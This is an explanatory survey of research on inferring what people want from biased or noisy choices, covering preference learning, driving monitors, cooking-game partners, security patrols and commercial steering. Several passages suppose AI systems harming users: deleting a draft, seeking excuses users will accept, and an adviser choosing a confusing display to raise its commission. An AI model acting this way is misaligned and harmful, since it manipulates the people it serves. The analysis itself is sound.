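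The Linda problem is a well-known example of a shared mistake. People read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Horter and colleagues took about 29,000 questions designed to trigger 29 such biases and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Mistral 7B, a small language model, gave the correct answer 42 per cent of the time before training on these comparisons and about 2 per cent of the time afterwards. The result was much the same with λ set to 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. Few real data sets can be this biased, but on questions where most raters make the same mistake, standard training will teach it to the model.

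### How much somebody cares

Even when people's mistakes are random, an AI system can infer only the product of λ and the payoff gap from their choices. If Nora picks one option over another 73 per cent of the time, she may care little and choose carefully, with a gap of 1 and λ = 1, or care a lot and choose carelessly, with a gap of 10 and λ = 0.1.

This matters mainly because people choose less precisely when a decision is harder. If Nora's λ were the same for every decision, the assistant could still tell which things she cares about more. But suppose she picks the better of two coffees 73 per cent of the time, and the better of two insurance policies equally often. Her λ might be 1 for coffees, which are easy to compare, and 0.1 for policies, which are hard to compare. The gap in value to her would then be 1 between the coffees and 10 between the policies. An assistant that uses one λ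 for both will conclude that she cares as much about the coffee as about the insurance.

Prices can help measure how much the difference in quality between the policies is worth to Nora, whatever her λ is. If she is equally likely to choose either policy once the worse one is €30 cheaper, the difference is worth €30 to her. This works only if her errors are as likely to favour one policy as the other. If she underestimates the risk of a flood, the €30 reflects that misjudgement as well as what she wants.

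The formula also gives 73 per cent with λ = −1 and a gap of −1. These values describe a person who would be better off with the other option and tends to choose whatever is worse for her. Her choices alone cannot rule out this solution, although it looks absurd.

### Opposite wants, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the difficulty extends far beyond the logit formula. They describe a person as a set of wants and a "planner" that turns those wants into actions, biases included. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner turns those wants into that behaviour, because a planner can produce the same behaviour no matter what the person wants.

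Watching her for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises even when they assume that the system knows what she would do in every possible situation. Their problem is therefore worse than a more familiar one, which arises even with rational people. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, many different wants can lead to the same behaviour. A system can often reduce that ambiguity by watching a rational person in a range of environments.

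Scientists face a similar difficulty, since countless theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether the same preference would identify the right wants. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the planner. The table applies their argument to Nora's train journeys.

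| What Nora wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She does what she does, whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does at each moment | She always does what she wants most at that moment |
| To avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment | She always does what she wants least at that moment |
| Comfort, money and time, in some proportion | She tries to get them, but she is hasty and sometimes misjudges things |

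The explanations in the first three rows are silly, but their programs are about as short as possible because they contain almost nothing beyond a description of her behaviour, which every explanation has to include. The sensible explanation in the last row also has to specify how hasty she is and what she misjudges. It has a twin in which Nora wants discomfort, expense and delay, but is as bad at getting them as the original Nora is good at avoiding them. The twin's program is longer by only a couple of minus signs. An assistant that settled on the twin would predict her choices perfectly and then try to make her journeys as unpleasant as it could.

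The argument about the twin holds in any ordinary programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons, though not a proof, to think that sensible explanations are longer than silly ones. Human biases take a lot of information to describe because a full account would have to include many small details. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

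Yet people work out each other's wants every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that only four tens would beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice stays in. She may want to win and have judged from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he does have them. An observer who could see her reasoning might be able to tell what she wants, but only if he knew which parts of it were about the cards and which were about Bob.

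Engineers can rule out the reversed twin by assuming that people mostly try to get what they want and are reasonably good at it. Nearly every practical system makes this sensible assumption, but it leaves smaller questions open, such as whether Nora takes the direct train because she prefers it or because she is in a hurry.

### When a system mistakes a bias for noise

Most systems that infer what people want treat every departure from the best choice as random noise. To measure how much harm this does, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people whose wants and biases they knew, because they could not have checked the inferences against the wants of real people.

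They built the biases by altering the Bellman equation, which describes how an ideal planner values her situation. The value of a situation is the immediate reward from the best available action plus the value of the next situation, averaged over the possible outcomes, with later rewards counting a little less. Each bias changes part of this calculation. A noisy person does not always take the best action. An optimist exaggerates the probability of good outcomes, a loss-averse person feels a loss more than an equal gain, and a short-sighted person gives later rewards too little weight or ignores them.

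A program then inferred each simulated person's wants from her behaviour. When it used the logit formula for someone with a systematic bias, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations, but a systematic bias shifts choices in the same direction each time. In one example, a short-sighted walker on a grid heads for a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far off for her to consider. The logit formula can explain her route only if the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one, so the program infers that it is.

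When the program had a correct model of a person's bias, it often inferred what they wanted better than it would have for a perfectly rational person. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, without losing speed. They gave her one of four levels of concern about speed and had the program infer which. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between the two cars at every level, so the program couldn't tell how much speed mattered to her. It gave the true level a probability of about 25 per cent, the same as guessing. When she planned only three steps ahead, she still merged if she cared little about speed, but if she cared a lot she went off the road to overtake the front car. The program then typically gave the true level a probability of about 50 per cent.

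Noise can be informative in the same way. A perfectly precise person always takes the better of two options, whether it is better by one euro or by a thousand. A noisy person takes it more often when the gap is larger, so a system that knows her λ can infer the size of the gap from how often she does.

Seven of the eight biases that Chan and colleagues tested improved the inference at some strength, provided the program was given the exact type and strength of the bias. No real system has that information. The result most useful to designers is probably that when the program assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, it still did better in many cases than with the logit formula. It also did better when it modelled the wrong form of short-sightedness. A designer who suspects that customers neglect long-term costs should therefore build a rough version of that bias into the model,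 even if she can only guess its strength.

### How far a small error can spread

Treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy is a large error, but even a small error in the model can badly distort what the system infers. Hong and colleagues proved this for the worst case, where actions lie on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel. However small the model's error, the squared error in the inferred wants can be more than half the largest possible.

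To prove this, they imagine a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, except that if she had certain wants, she would be strongly drawn to the precise actions the system happened to observe. If the system saw her turn the wheel by 12.3 degrees, for example, the attraction would cover practically nothing on either side of that angle, so it would hardly affect her overall behaviour. But it would affect every action in the data, and the system would misread them all. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, which seems right, because the person's bias would have to coincide exactly with the data.

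They also proved a reassuring result, which holds under a condition:

average squared error in wants ≤ (2/c) × error of the human model

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving this error also halves the limit on the squared error in the inferred wants. The number c is how quickly the observed actions become less probable as the assumed wants move away from the best fit.

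The condition, called strong log-concavity, implies that as a want grows stronger, an action that has started to lose appeal cannot regain it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, liking chocolate even more should not make her switch to vanilla. Most choices seem to work like this, but Hong and colleagues found a simple exception on a small grid. In an everyday version, one street leads to a gym and a café, and another leads to a park. The gym is worth between 0 and 10 to Nora, the café is worth 10 minus that number, and the park is always worth 6. She takes the first street if the gym is worth more than 6 or less than 4, and goes to the park if it is worth something in between. A system that only sees her turn into the first street cannot tell whether she prefers the gym or the café, and a slight error in its model could change its conclusion from one to the other.

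Even when the condition holds, the limit may be too loose to be useful. For a logit choice between two options, c is λ²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the option she chose. With λ = 1 and p = 0.73, 2/c is about 10. With p = 0.99, it is about 200, because someone who almost always makes the same choice reveals little about how strongly she feels. The same c has to hold for every set of wants the system considers, so the least revealing case determines how loose the limit is. The proof also assumes that only one set of wants fits the data best, which sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

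In experiments, Hong and colleagues found no sign of the worst case. Some of their tests used simulated biases, and one used recordings of ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, which misleads a program that assumes skilled flying. As the researchers made the program's model of the players more like their real flying, its estimate of the pad's location became steadily more accurate.

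They had built the realistic model by training a program to imitate recordings of the same ten people flying to pads whose positions were known. A designer trying to discover what people want has no such recordings. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on their guarantee when its condition fails could get catastrophically bad results without knowing it.

### Learning the bias from behaviour

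Nobody can list every human bias, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to have the system learn them. They describe a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes too late. A system that models her mistakes only as random noise cannot distinguish underestimating the work from wanting to be late. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. A system that assumed she cared too much about short-term pleasure might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

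Armstrong and Mindermann's proof means that a system must make some assumption to learn both what a person wants and how her choices are biased. Shah and colleagues tried two such assumptions. In the first version, the system was given what the person wanted in some tasks, learned from those how she planned, and then inferred what she wanted in the rest. In the second, it was given none of her wants but assumed that she was close to rational. It first trained a neural network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred wants together until they fitted her behaviour.

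They tested both versions on twelve simulated walkers in small mazes. One walker was perfectly rational, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows the share of the maximum possible reward that a robot would earn for the walkers by acting on the inferred wants.

| Method | Average share of the greatest possible reward |
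|---|---|
| Assume the person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| Assume the logit formula | 80% |
| Learn how she plans from tasks where her wants are known | 90% |
| Learn her planning and wants together, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| The same, without that starting point | 3% |

In the last row, the system made no assumption about rationality. The wants it inferred were practically useless, even though it had 8,000 examples of behaviour to learn from.

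Learning also lost some reward, because a neural network only approximates planning. For the perfectly rational walker, an exact calculation earned 98 per cent of the possible reward, compared with about 87 per cent for the learned versions. The exact calculation treated everyone as close to rational, but it still earned between 88 and 99 per cent for the five walkers with a bias and no noise, while the learned versions earned between 81 and 92. It did badly with some of the noisy walkers, earning only 9 per cent in two cases, whereas the learned versions never fell below 75. Shah and colleagues concluded that designers should combine learning with what psychologists already know about biases. Neural networks have improved enormously since 2019, so approximate planning may now lose less reward, but designers would still need to make an assumption.

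Both versions also assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This may not hold, since the students' level of reasoning in one guessing game barely predicted their level in the next. A system could learn how Nora plans her train journeys and still be wrong about how she plans her holidays.

### Recent attempts to separate biases from wants

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 take the middle course that Shah and colleagues recommended, in which the designers decide what form a human limitation takes and the system estimates how strong it is.

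In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tended not to notice ice and drove over patches of it between traffic cones. Standard reward inference attributes behaviour to what a person wants. Even when it could assign her a liking for ice and adjust how noisy her choices were and how patient she was, it reproduced her driving badly. The imitation was more erratic, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided one of the two patches she drove over.

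A model that included attention could recover what simulated drivers tended to notice. In scenes taken from real traffic, it needed about 12 minutes of driving. But Banerjee and colleagues gave the program the drivers' preferences, and left the harder task of inferring preferences and attention together to future work.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) makes a similar simplification in its work on memory. Someone who looks for her phone in odd places may be acting sensibly on a false memory of where she left it. In the paper's test, a simulated person searched a maze, and the program was given what she was looking for and what form her forgetting took. From fewer than 100 of her steps, it estimated how fast her memory faded and what she currently believed. An assistant could use these estimates to decide whether to remind her or tell her where to go.

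Other researchers start from what people want. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot infers what a person wants from her demonstrations but allows that she may have attended to some features of the task and neglected others. It then uses further demonstrations that target particular features, and assumes a different pattern of precision for these than for the first ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning a task, whereas most earlier methods assume that the way a person chooses stays fixed. A separate problem arises when the system's actions change what people want.

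Horter and colleagues tried to stop language models from learning their raters' biases by letting λ vary from one comparison to the next. A second language model estimates how likely it is that the rater's preferred answer reflects a bias, and the more likely that is, the lower the λ for that comparison. Suppose three raters prefer the wrong answer and one prefers the right one. If λ is 0.1 for each of the first three comparisons and 0.9 for the fourth, the best-fitting scores still put the right answer ahead by about 1.7.

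When the experiment used three biased preferences for every correct one, this method raised the trained model's accuracy from about 2 to 68 per cent. With five, accuracy reached 54 per cent. The improvement depended on how well the judge detected each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it detected little better than by guessing.

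The judge supplies a normative assumption by deciding which preferences count as mistakes. In the Linda problem, it can use logic to identify the mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and defend their method by saying it applies only to biases that psychologists have documented over many years. Nora's train journeys are a harder case because a judge could attribute her choices to haste when she really does hate changing trains, and more bookings from the same app would not reveal the error. The assistant could learn more by showing her the trains in random order and checking whether she still picks the direct one when it isn't at the top.

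## When does a better model of people make an AI system safer or more helpful?

A travel assistant that misreads Nora wastes €10 a trip, but a self-driving car that misreads her at a roundabout can hit her, and it has only seconds to correct its prediction. Researchers have tested models of human behavior in systems including self-driving cars, partners in a cooking game and planners of security patrols. Systems with such a model usually did better than systems that assumed people were perfectly rational or that planned for the worst case, but the model was not always the reason.

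### A car that checks how well its model fits

A self-driving car can have a safety monitor, a separate program that takes the controls when a crash is close. A traditional monitor works out every situation in which the car could not avoid a crash if the other driver tried as hard as possible to cause one, and takes over when the car is about to enter one of those situations. This is safe, but because drivers rarely try to cause crashes, the monitor often breaks off a merge just as the other driver is making room.

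In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) used a human model to shrink the set of situations that trigger the monitor. Their model assumes that a driver wants to keep up her speed, drive smoothly, stay on her path, make progress and avoid a crash. In the model, she is either a follower, who responds to what the car does, or a leader, who chooses her own path and expects the car to respond. In either role, she picks among possible paths by the logit formula, with precision λ.

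The car knows neither her role nor her λ in advance, so it estimates both as she drives:

1. It considers six possible drivers, a leader and a follower at each of three precisions (0.1, 1 and 20).
2. It compares her last two seconds of driving with what each of the six would probably have done, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. It combines the six predictions, weighted by those probabilities, into a chance for each path she might take next.
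4. It drops every path with a chance of 0.001 or less, and notes the most extreme braking, acceleration and turning in the paths that remain.
5. It recalculates the dangerous situations on the assumption that she may do anything within those limits.

If the driver behaves as the model predicts, high values of the precision λ become more probable, so the monitor has fewer paths to guard against and interferes less. If she does not, the probability shifts to λ = 0.1, where almost every path is about equally likely. The limits then widen until the monitor again guards against nearly anything she could physically do. A low λ means only that the model fits her badly, which may be because she is careless or because she wants something the model leaves out.

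Tian and colleagues simulated a driver who followed the model, a noisier version of that driver, and a distracted driver who kept her speed and steering constant. Each driver met the car 20 times in each setting. The table gives the override rate, the share of time the monitor was in control.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst-case monitor | Roundabout, monitor with human model | Highway, worst-case monitor | Highway, monitor with human model |
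|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The car never crashed with either monitor. With the human model, the car's own score for the trip at the roundabout rose by 28 per cent when the driver behaved as the model predicted, but hardly at all when she was distracted.

Two further tests show that the car drove more smoothly because of the human model and stayed safe because it kept checking whether that model fitted. Without the estimate of λ, the car relied completely on the model and collided with the distracted driver in 25 per cent of encounters. With the estimate but a model in which drivers ignore the car, it never crashed, but the override rate with a cooperative driver went back up to 24.7.

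### Why a good average is not enough

A simplified example shows why the car needs a range of precisions, not just a good estimate of the average. Suppose 95 drivers in 100 are attentive, with λ = 20, and five are distracted, with λ = 0.1. The car pulls out, and braking is better for the other driver by 2. An attentive driver almost always brakes, but a distracted one fails to brake 45 per cent of the time. The overall chance that a driver fails to brake is therefore 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2.3 per cent.

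The average precision is about 19. A car that used this figure for every driver would put the chance of a driver not braking at practically zero, so it would ignore the possibility and leave itself no room. Although the average is correct and describes most drivers well, nearly all the danger comes from the few it does not describe. A car that includes both types of driver in its calculation keeps guarding against those few. With a cut-off of 0.001, it would have to see the same driver respond sensibly six times before it stopped guarding against that driver.

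Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real cars, treating one car in each pair as the robot. The monitor with the human model flagged significantly fewer encounters as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did. This is good evidence about false alarms but weaker evidence about safety, because a recorded driver cannot react to the robot. The recordings came from the same dataset the researchers had used to estimate what drivers want, which probably improved the model's results. Even so, the monitor with the human model was more cautious than the real drivers, who regularly entered situations it classified as dangerous.

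### Cooking with a partner

A self-driving car mostly needs to stay out of people's way, but a system that works with someone has to adapt its actions to theirs. Game-playing programs are often trained through self-play, in which a program practises against copies of itself. This prepares a system badly for working with people. It produced champions at Go and other competitive games, where a human opponent's mistakes only help the program.

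In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small games to show how expecting perfect play affects a program differently in competition and cooperation. In the competitive game, the program chooses a move that would earn 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but gets 1, the worst possible result, when the partner makes a mistake.

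The researchers tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, they collected about 16 recordings of two people playing together. They used half the recordings to train a program that imitates people, and then trained an agent to cook with this imitator. They trained a second imitator on the other half, and it stood in for people in the first round of tests.

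Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in. Then 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than its rivals in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Overall, its lead was statistically significant over both self-play and a variant that trained a population of agents together. In some cases, it and its human partner outscored two people playing together.

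The self-play agents developed rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually expected traffic to flow in one direction and kept bumping into people coming the other way until those people gave up. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for soup while their partner filled the other. People learned to work around some of these habits, which may be why the difference was smaller with real people than with the stand-in.

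The quality of the human model seems to have mattered too. In two kitchens the imitator was a very poor model of people, and the agent trained with it did less well there. Carroll and colleagues also tried a planner that used a human model to calculate its best move. The planner worked well when it had the exact model of its simulated partner. With the other imitator, which only approximated the partner, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. Its human model predicted a single action for each situation and made no allowance for error, so the planner could keep waiting for a move that never came.

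### A human model or a wider range of partners?

The imitator was more erratic than a self-play partner, so training with it exposed the agent to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that this variety alone, rather than the imitator's resemblance to people, explained the benefit. This was partly because agents trained in a population, which should also have become more adaptable, had the same trouble with people as self-play agents did. But they accepted that a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

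Later work supports this explanation more strongly than the earlier work did. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi with artificial partners that were deliberately given different conventions (ways of sharing the work). In a study with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner, although its lead was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). An agent can therefore become a good partner for people without a model of how they play.

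But the training partners need to have the kinds of preferences that people might have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. Her partner is an agent trained with varied artificial cooks that all tried to score as many points as possible. It ignores what she is doing and adds onions to her tomatoes, which makes the soup worthless. The paper therefore recommends training with partners who have a range of preferences, including some that lower the score. Designers have to choose those preferences, so the method again relies on some knowledge of people.

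Carroll and colleagues also suggested that an agent could adapt to each new partner while playing, and *CooT* (2025) is a recent attempt to build such an agent. Adapting to a particular person's limits is a more specific task. In tests on simulated people, Zhu, Katt and Kaski's program recovered how forgetful they were, and Banerjee and colleagues' program recovered how inattentive they were. Finding out whether such estimates make an assistant more useful would require comparing assistants with and without them on real users.

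### Steering a partner towards a better result

An agent that adapts to its partner works around her mistakes. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) instead trained agents to change what the partner does. The agents learned only from recordings of people playing with each other, so they could not test tactics on anyone during training.

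The recordings contained no complete examples of the tactics the agents needed, but they did contain parts of them. In one game, a player picks up a plate by mistake and leaves it on a counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby, stops what she is doing and uses it to serve soup. The training method can combine these parts to infer that putting a plate next to a partner will probably get her to serve.

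The researchers tested this on two tasks with new rewards. A soup was worth double in one kitchen if the human partner delivered it, and in the other if it contained only tomatoes. A partner who played for the ordinary reward would choose badly. Ten people tested the agents, in 30 games for each kitchen and method. The new agent scored higher than an agent that imitated all the recordings, one that imitated only the ten best, and one trained with a population of artificial cooks. The imitators had learned from the same human players, so the new agent beat them by using the recordings better, which included learning how people react.

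A second experiment tested a more explicit human model. Soups made only of tomatoes were again worth double, and players could block each other in the kitchens. The agent summarised its partner's current strategy in eight numbers, estimated from the last few moments of play, and used them to choose its own actions. It blocked its partner when she headed for the onions and went back to its own work when she turned to the tomatoes.

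Two comparisons help to explain its success. An agent that had the same recent history but did not learn to summarise the partner's strategy did much better than agents without any history, but clearly worse than the agent with the explicit model. When the researchers replaced the human partner with a program that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same. The better agent's advantage therefore depended on having a partner whose behaviour it could change, rather than on cooking skill alone.

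Hong, Levine and Dragan also report that teams earned far more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, and take this as a sign that the partner was improving. But part of the rise may be due to every game starting with empty pots, which means any team needs time before it can serve its first soup.

The higher scores count as help only if the partner wants what the agent is working towards. The researchers warn that an agent that lacks knowledge of people's values can push them towards the wrong goal. If it has misread what somebody wants, a better model of how she reacts makes it better at getting in her way. Players in the game could only move, wait and handle objects, so the study did not compare blocking a partner with the gentler option of telling her something. Outside the game, an agent could tell its partner that tomatoes are worth double, or give her an explanation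 chosen to improve her decision.

### Guards, treasure and predictable attackers

In the kitchen game, both players gain when the human plays better, but security planners want attackers to choose badly. They use a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender with too few guards commits to a random patrol plan, and an attacker studies the plan and then picks a target. The attacker doesn't have to guess what the defender will do, so the model doesn't need levels of reasoning. However, the defender doesn't know how reliably the attacker will pick the best target.

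Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, studied this with an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles airport. Three guards protect eight gates. For each gate, the player sees the chance that it is guarded, the reward for choosing it if it is unguarded and the penalty if it is guarded. One gate, for example, is guarded 59 per cent of the time and offers a gain of 8 points or a loss of 3, so choosing it is worth about 1.5 points on average.

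Fitting the logit formula to people's choices gave a λ of 0.55. At that precision, a gate worth 2 points less than the best one still attracts a third as many attempts. The researchers then compared patrol plans on new players, at least 80 for each game. Plans based on quantal response did significantly better than worst-case plans in all seven sets of payoffs, and better than plans for a perfectly rational attacker in six. Other plans, which allowed only for small mistakes, left one gate almost unguarded because it offered the attacker a gain of 1 or a loss of 10. About one player in ten chose it anyway, and the defender lost 6 points whenever no guard was there.

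These plans protect some people by exploiting the predictable errors of others. Yang and colleagues object to assuming perfect rationality partly because it "fails to exploit known weaknesses" in how attackers decide. Most people would approve of exploiting attackers' errors to protect an airport.

Early results left it unclear whether the human model was responsible for the improvement. A rival method, MATCH, does not model the attacker's mistakes. It limits the defender's loss from such a mistake in proportion to the attacker's own loss. Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, report that MATCH did significantly better than quantal response in more than 100 sets of payoffs. MATCH stayed ahead in 15 of the sets where it had done best, even after researchers re-estimated quantal response's λ for each set.

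Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the error lay in the payoffs that the formula used. Their new model replaces each gate's expected value with a simple score:

score = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

The penalty is negative. The logit formula, with λ set to 1, turns the scores into choices. Raising the chance of a guard by 10 percentage points deters people about as much as removing 2.7 points of reward. In a statistical test on 100 sets of payoffs not used for fitting, the new model's predictions were consistent with people's choices 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for ordinary quantal response.

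Better prediction led to better patrols. In 22 sets of payoffs, plans based on the new model beat MATCH 13 times and lost once, with no significant difference in the other eight. Adding the new score to MATCH produced a version that beat the original 11 times and lost three times. When the model was also used to tune MATCH's main setting, the model-based plans led it by only five wins to three. Here the gain came from the human model, since it improved both methods. Against Israeli intelligence specialists, who played more rationally than the online volunteers, the model-based plans still did better than plans designed for a perfectly rational attacker, but their advantage over MATCH was more limited.

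### Patrols in Boston harbour

The US Coast Guard has used quantal response outside the laboratory. Its PROTECT system, described in *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012), began scheduling patrols in the port of Boston in April 2011. Risk analysts gave each target a value based on the possible deaths, injuries and economic damage. The system then calculated how often boats should visit each of nine areas and what the crews should do there, and drew the schedules at random.

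Nobody could fit λ to the choices of real terrorists, so Coast Guard experts ruled out an attacker who chooses at random (λ = 0) and one who never errs (infinite λ), and settled on a range from 0.5 to 4. The designers chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result across that range. In simulations, patrols planned with this value did better across the whole range than patrols planned for a perfectly rational attacker. They also held up better when crews missed part of a patrol or attackers misjudged the schedule. These results show that the plan can work well even if λ is wrong, but not that terrorists follow the logit formula, since the simulated attackers were built to follow it.

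The evidence from the harbour is encouraging, but it is hard to tell what caused the improvements. Before PROTECT, patrols were scarce on one day of the week and peaked on another, a pattern an observant attacker could have used. Afterwards the weekly pattern disappeared, and boats consistently visited the more valuable areas more often. A Coast Guard team playing attackers judged the patrols a better deterrent than before. Crews also began to report illicit activity without any extra boats or staff, though there had been no documented reports before.

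Most of this could have happened without quantal response. Any system that randomises patrols and weights them by target value would have removed the weekly pattern, even one that assumes perfectly rational attackers, as the system at Los Angeles airport did. The Coast Guard also changed what crews did on patrol and gave them better guidance, and Shieh and colleagues credit the improvement to PROTECT and the guidance together. The evaluation has no data on real attackers' choices, and attacks on a port are probably too rare to supply any. The Coast Guard nevertheless considered the trial a success. According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, New York adopted the system in early 2012, and Los Angeles and Long Beach followed.

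Poaching happens often enough to test a model of poachers. Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, note that the predictions of earlier poacher models had not been validated in extensive field tests, and ran two rounds of such tests in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth Protected Area. In the same area, decision trees trained on poaching records had predicted attacks better than models similar to quantal response. A formula that works for online volunteers choosing among eight gates may therefore be wrong for poachers. When records are too sparse to show which model is better, *Conquering Adversary Behavioral Uncertainty in Security Games* proposes giving the attacker model a range of possible behaviour instead of a single estimate. Tian and colleagues' car takes a similar approach, but it can narrow the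 range within seconds by observing the driver, while rangers may wait months to find another snare and learn more about the poachers.

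## When does a better model of people work against them?

The patrol planners in Los Angeles and Boston used predictable human errors against attackers, and a shop or a bank can do the same to its customers. To steer someone, a system picks the action with the highest expected value by its own standard:

V(d) = Σ P(a | d) v(a)

Here d is something the system can do, such as display options in a particular way. P(a | d) is the probability, under the system's model of the person, that she then chooses a, and v(a) is what that choice is worth to the system. Replacing v(a) in the sum with u(a), what the choice is worth to her, gives the person's expected gain. Whether a better P helps her depends on whether v and u match, oppose each other or partly overlap.

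### When the goals match

Suppose v(a) = u(a) for every choice a and the system's predictions are correct. The action with the highest V then gives the person the highest expected gain of any action available to the system. A system with a worse model can at best match that gain, so a better model cannot hurt her. But this result holds only under conditions that often fail.

Improving one part of a system's predictions can leave a person worse off if another part is still wrong. Suppose a travel assistant reminds Nora when to leave for the station, which is 20 minutes away. Its map wrongly puts the station 10 minutes away, and it wrongly predicts that she takes 20 minutes to leave home after a reminder, when she takes 10. The errors cancel out, so it reminds her 30 minutes before the train and she arrives just in time. If the assistant then learns that she needs only 10 minutes to leave,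 it reminds her 20 minutes before the train, and she misses it.

The assistant's goal also has to be what Nora wants, not a stand-in such as her ratings. If its developers train it to earn high ratings, a better model of her will help it find the excuse for a late train that she is most likely to accept.

Finally, Nora must not react to being modelled. If she works out that her reminders come early because she dawdles, she may start to dawdle longer. People may also make worse choices because they believe something has predicted what they will choose, as Naito and Shirado's participants did when they gave up a guaranteed dollar.

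### When the goals are opposed

In a purely competitive game, the system wins exactly what the person loses, so a correct model of the person leaves them with the worst result the system can bring about. Suppose Nora plays rock-paper-scissors against a program for €1 a round, and she plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A program with a correct model of her always plays paper. It wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it gains 25 cents a round on average. A program that models her as perfectly rational predicts that she will play all three equally often, which gives each of its own moves the same expected payoff. If it picks at random, it gains nothing on average.

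Nora can protect herself by playing all three equally often and at random, because no model can then predict her well enough to profit. A customer choosing insurance can't protect themselves this way, because a policy picked at random is unlikely to be a good one.

### An adviser with two plans

Most commercial relationships fall between these extremes. Suppose an AI adviser shows a buyer two phone plans. Plan X is worth 10 to her and pays the adviser nothing. Plan Y is worth 8 to her and pays the adviser a commission of 3. She chooses by the logit formula, so she picks Y with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2λ)). The adviser can influence λ by how it displays the plans.

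| Display | λ | Chance that she picks Y | Her expected gain | Adviser's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | 2% | 9.96 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 27% | 9.46 | 0.81 |
| Confusing | 0.1 | 45% | 9.10 | 1.35 |

An adviser that models how confusion leads to mistakes can pick the confusing display to maximize its commission or the clear one to maximize her gain. An adviser that assumes perfect rationality predicts that she will choose X with either display, so it has no basis for picking one to exploit or protect her. If the confusing display happens to be the default, it will show her that one unintentionally.

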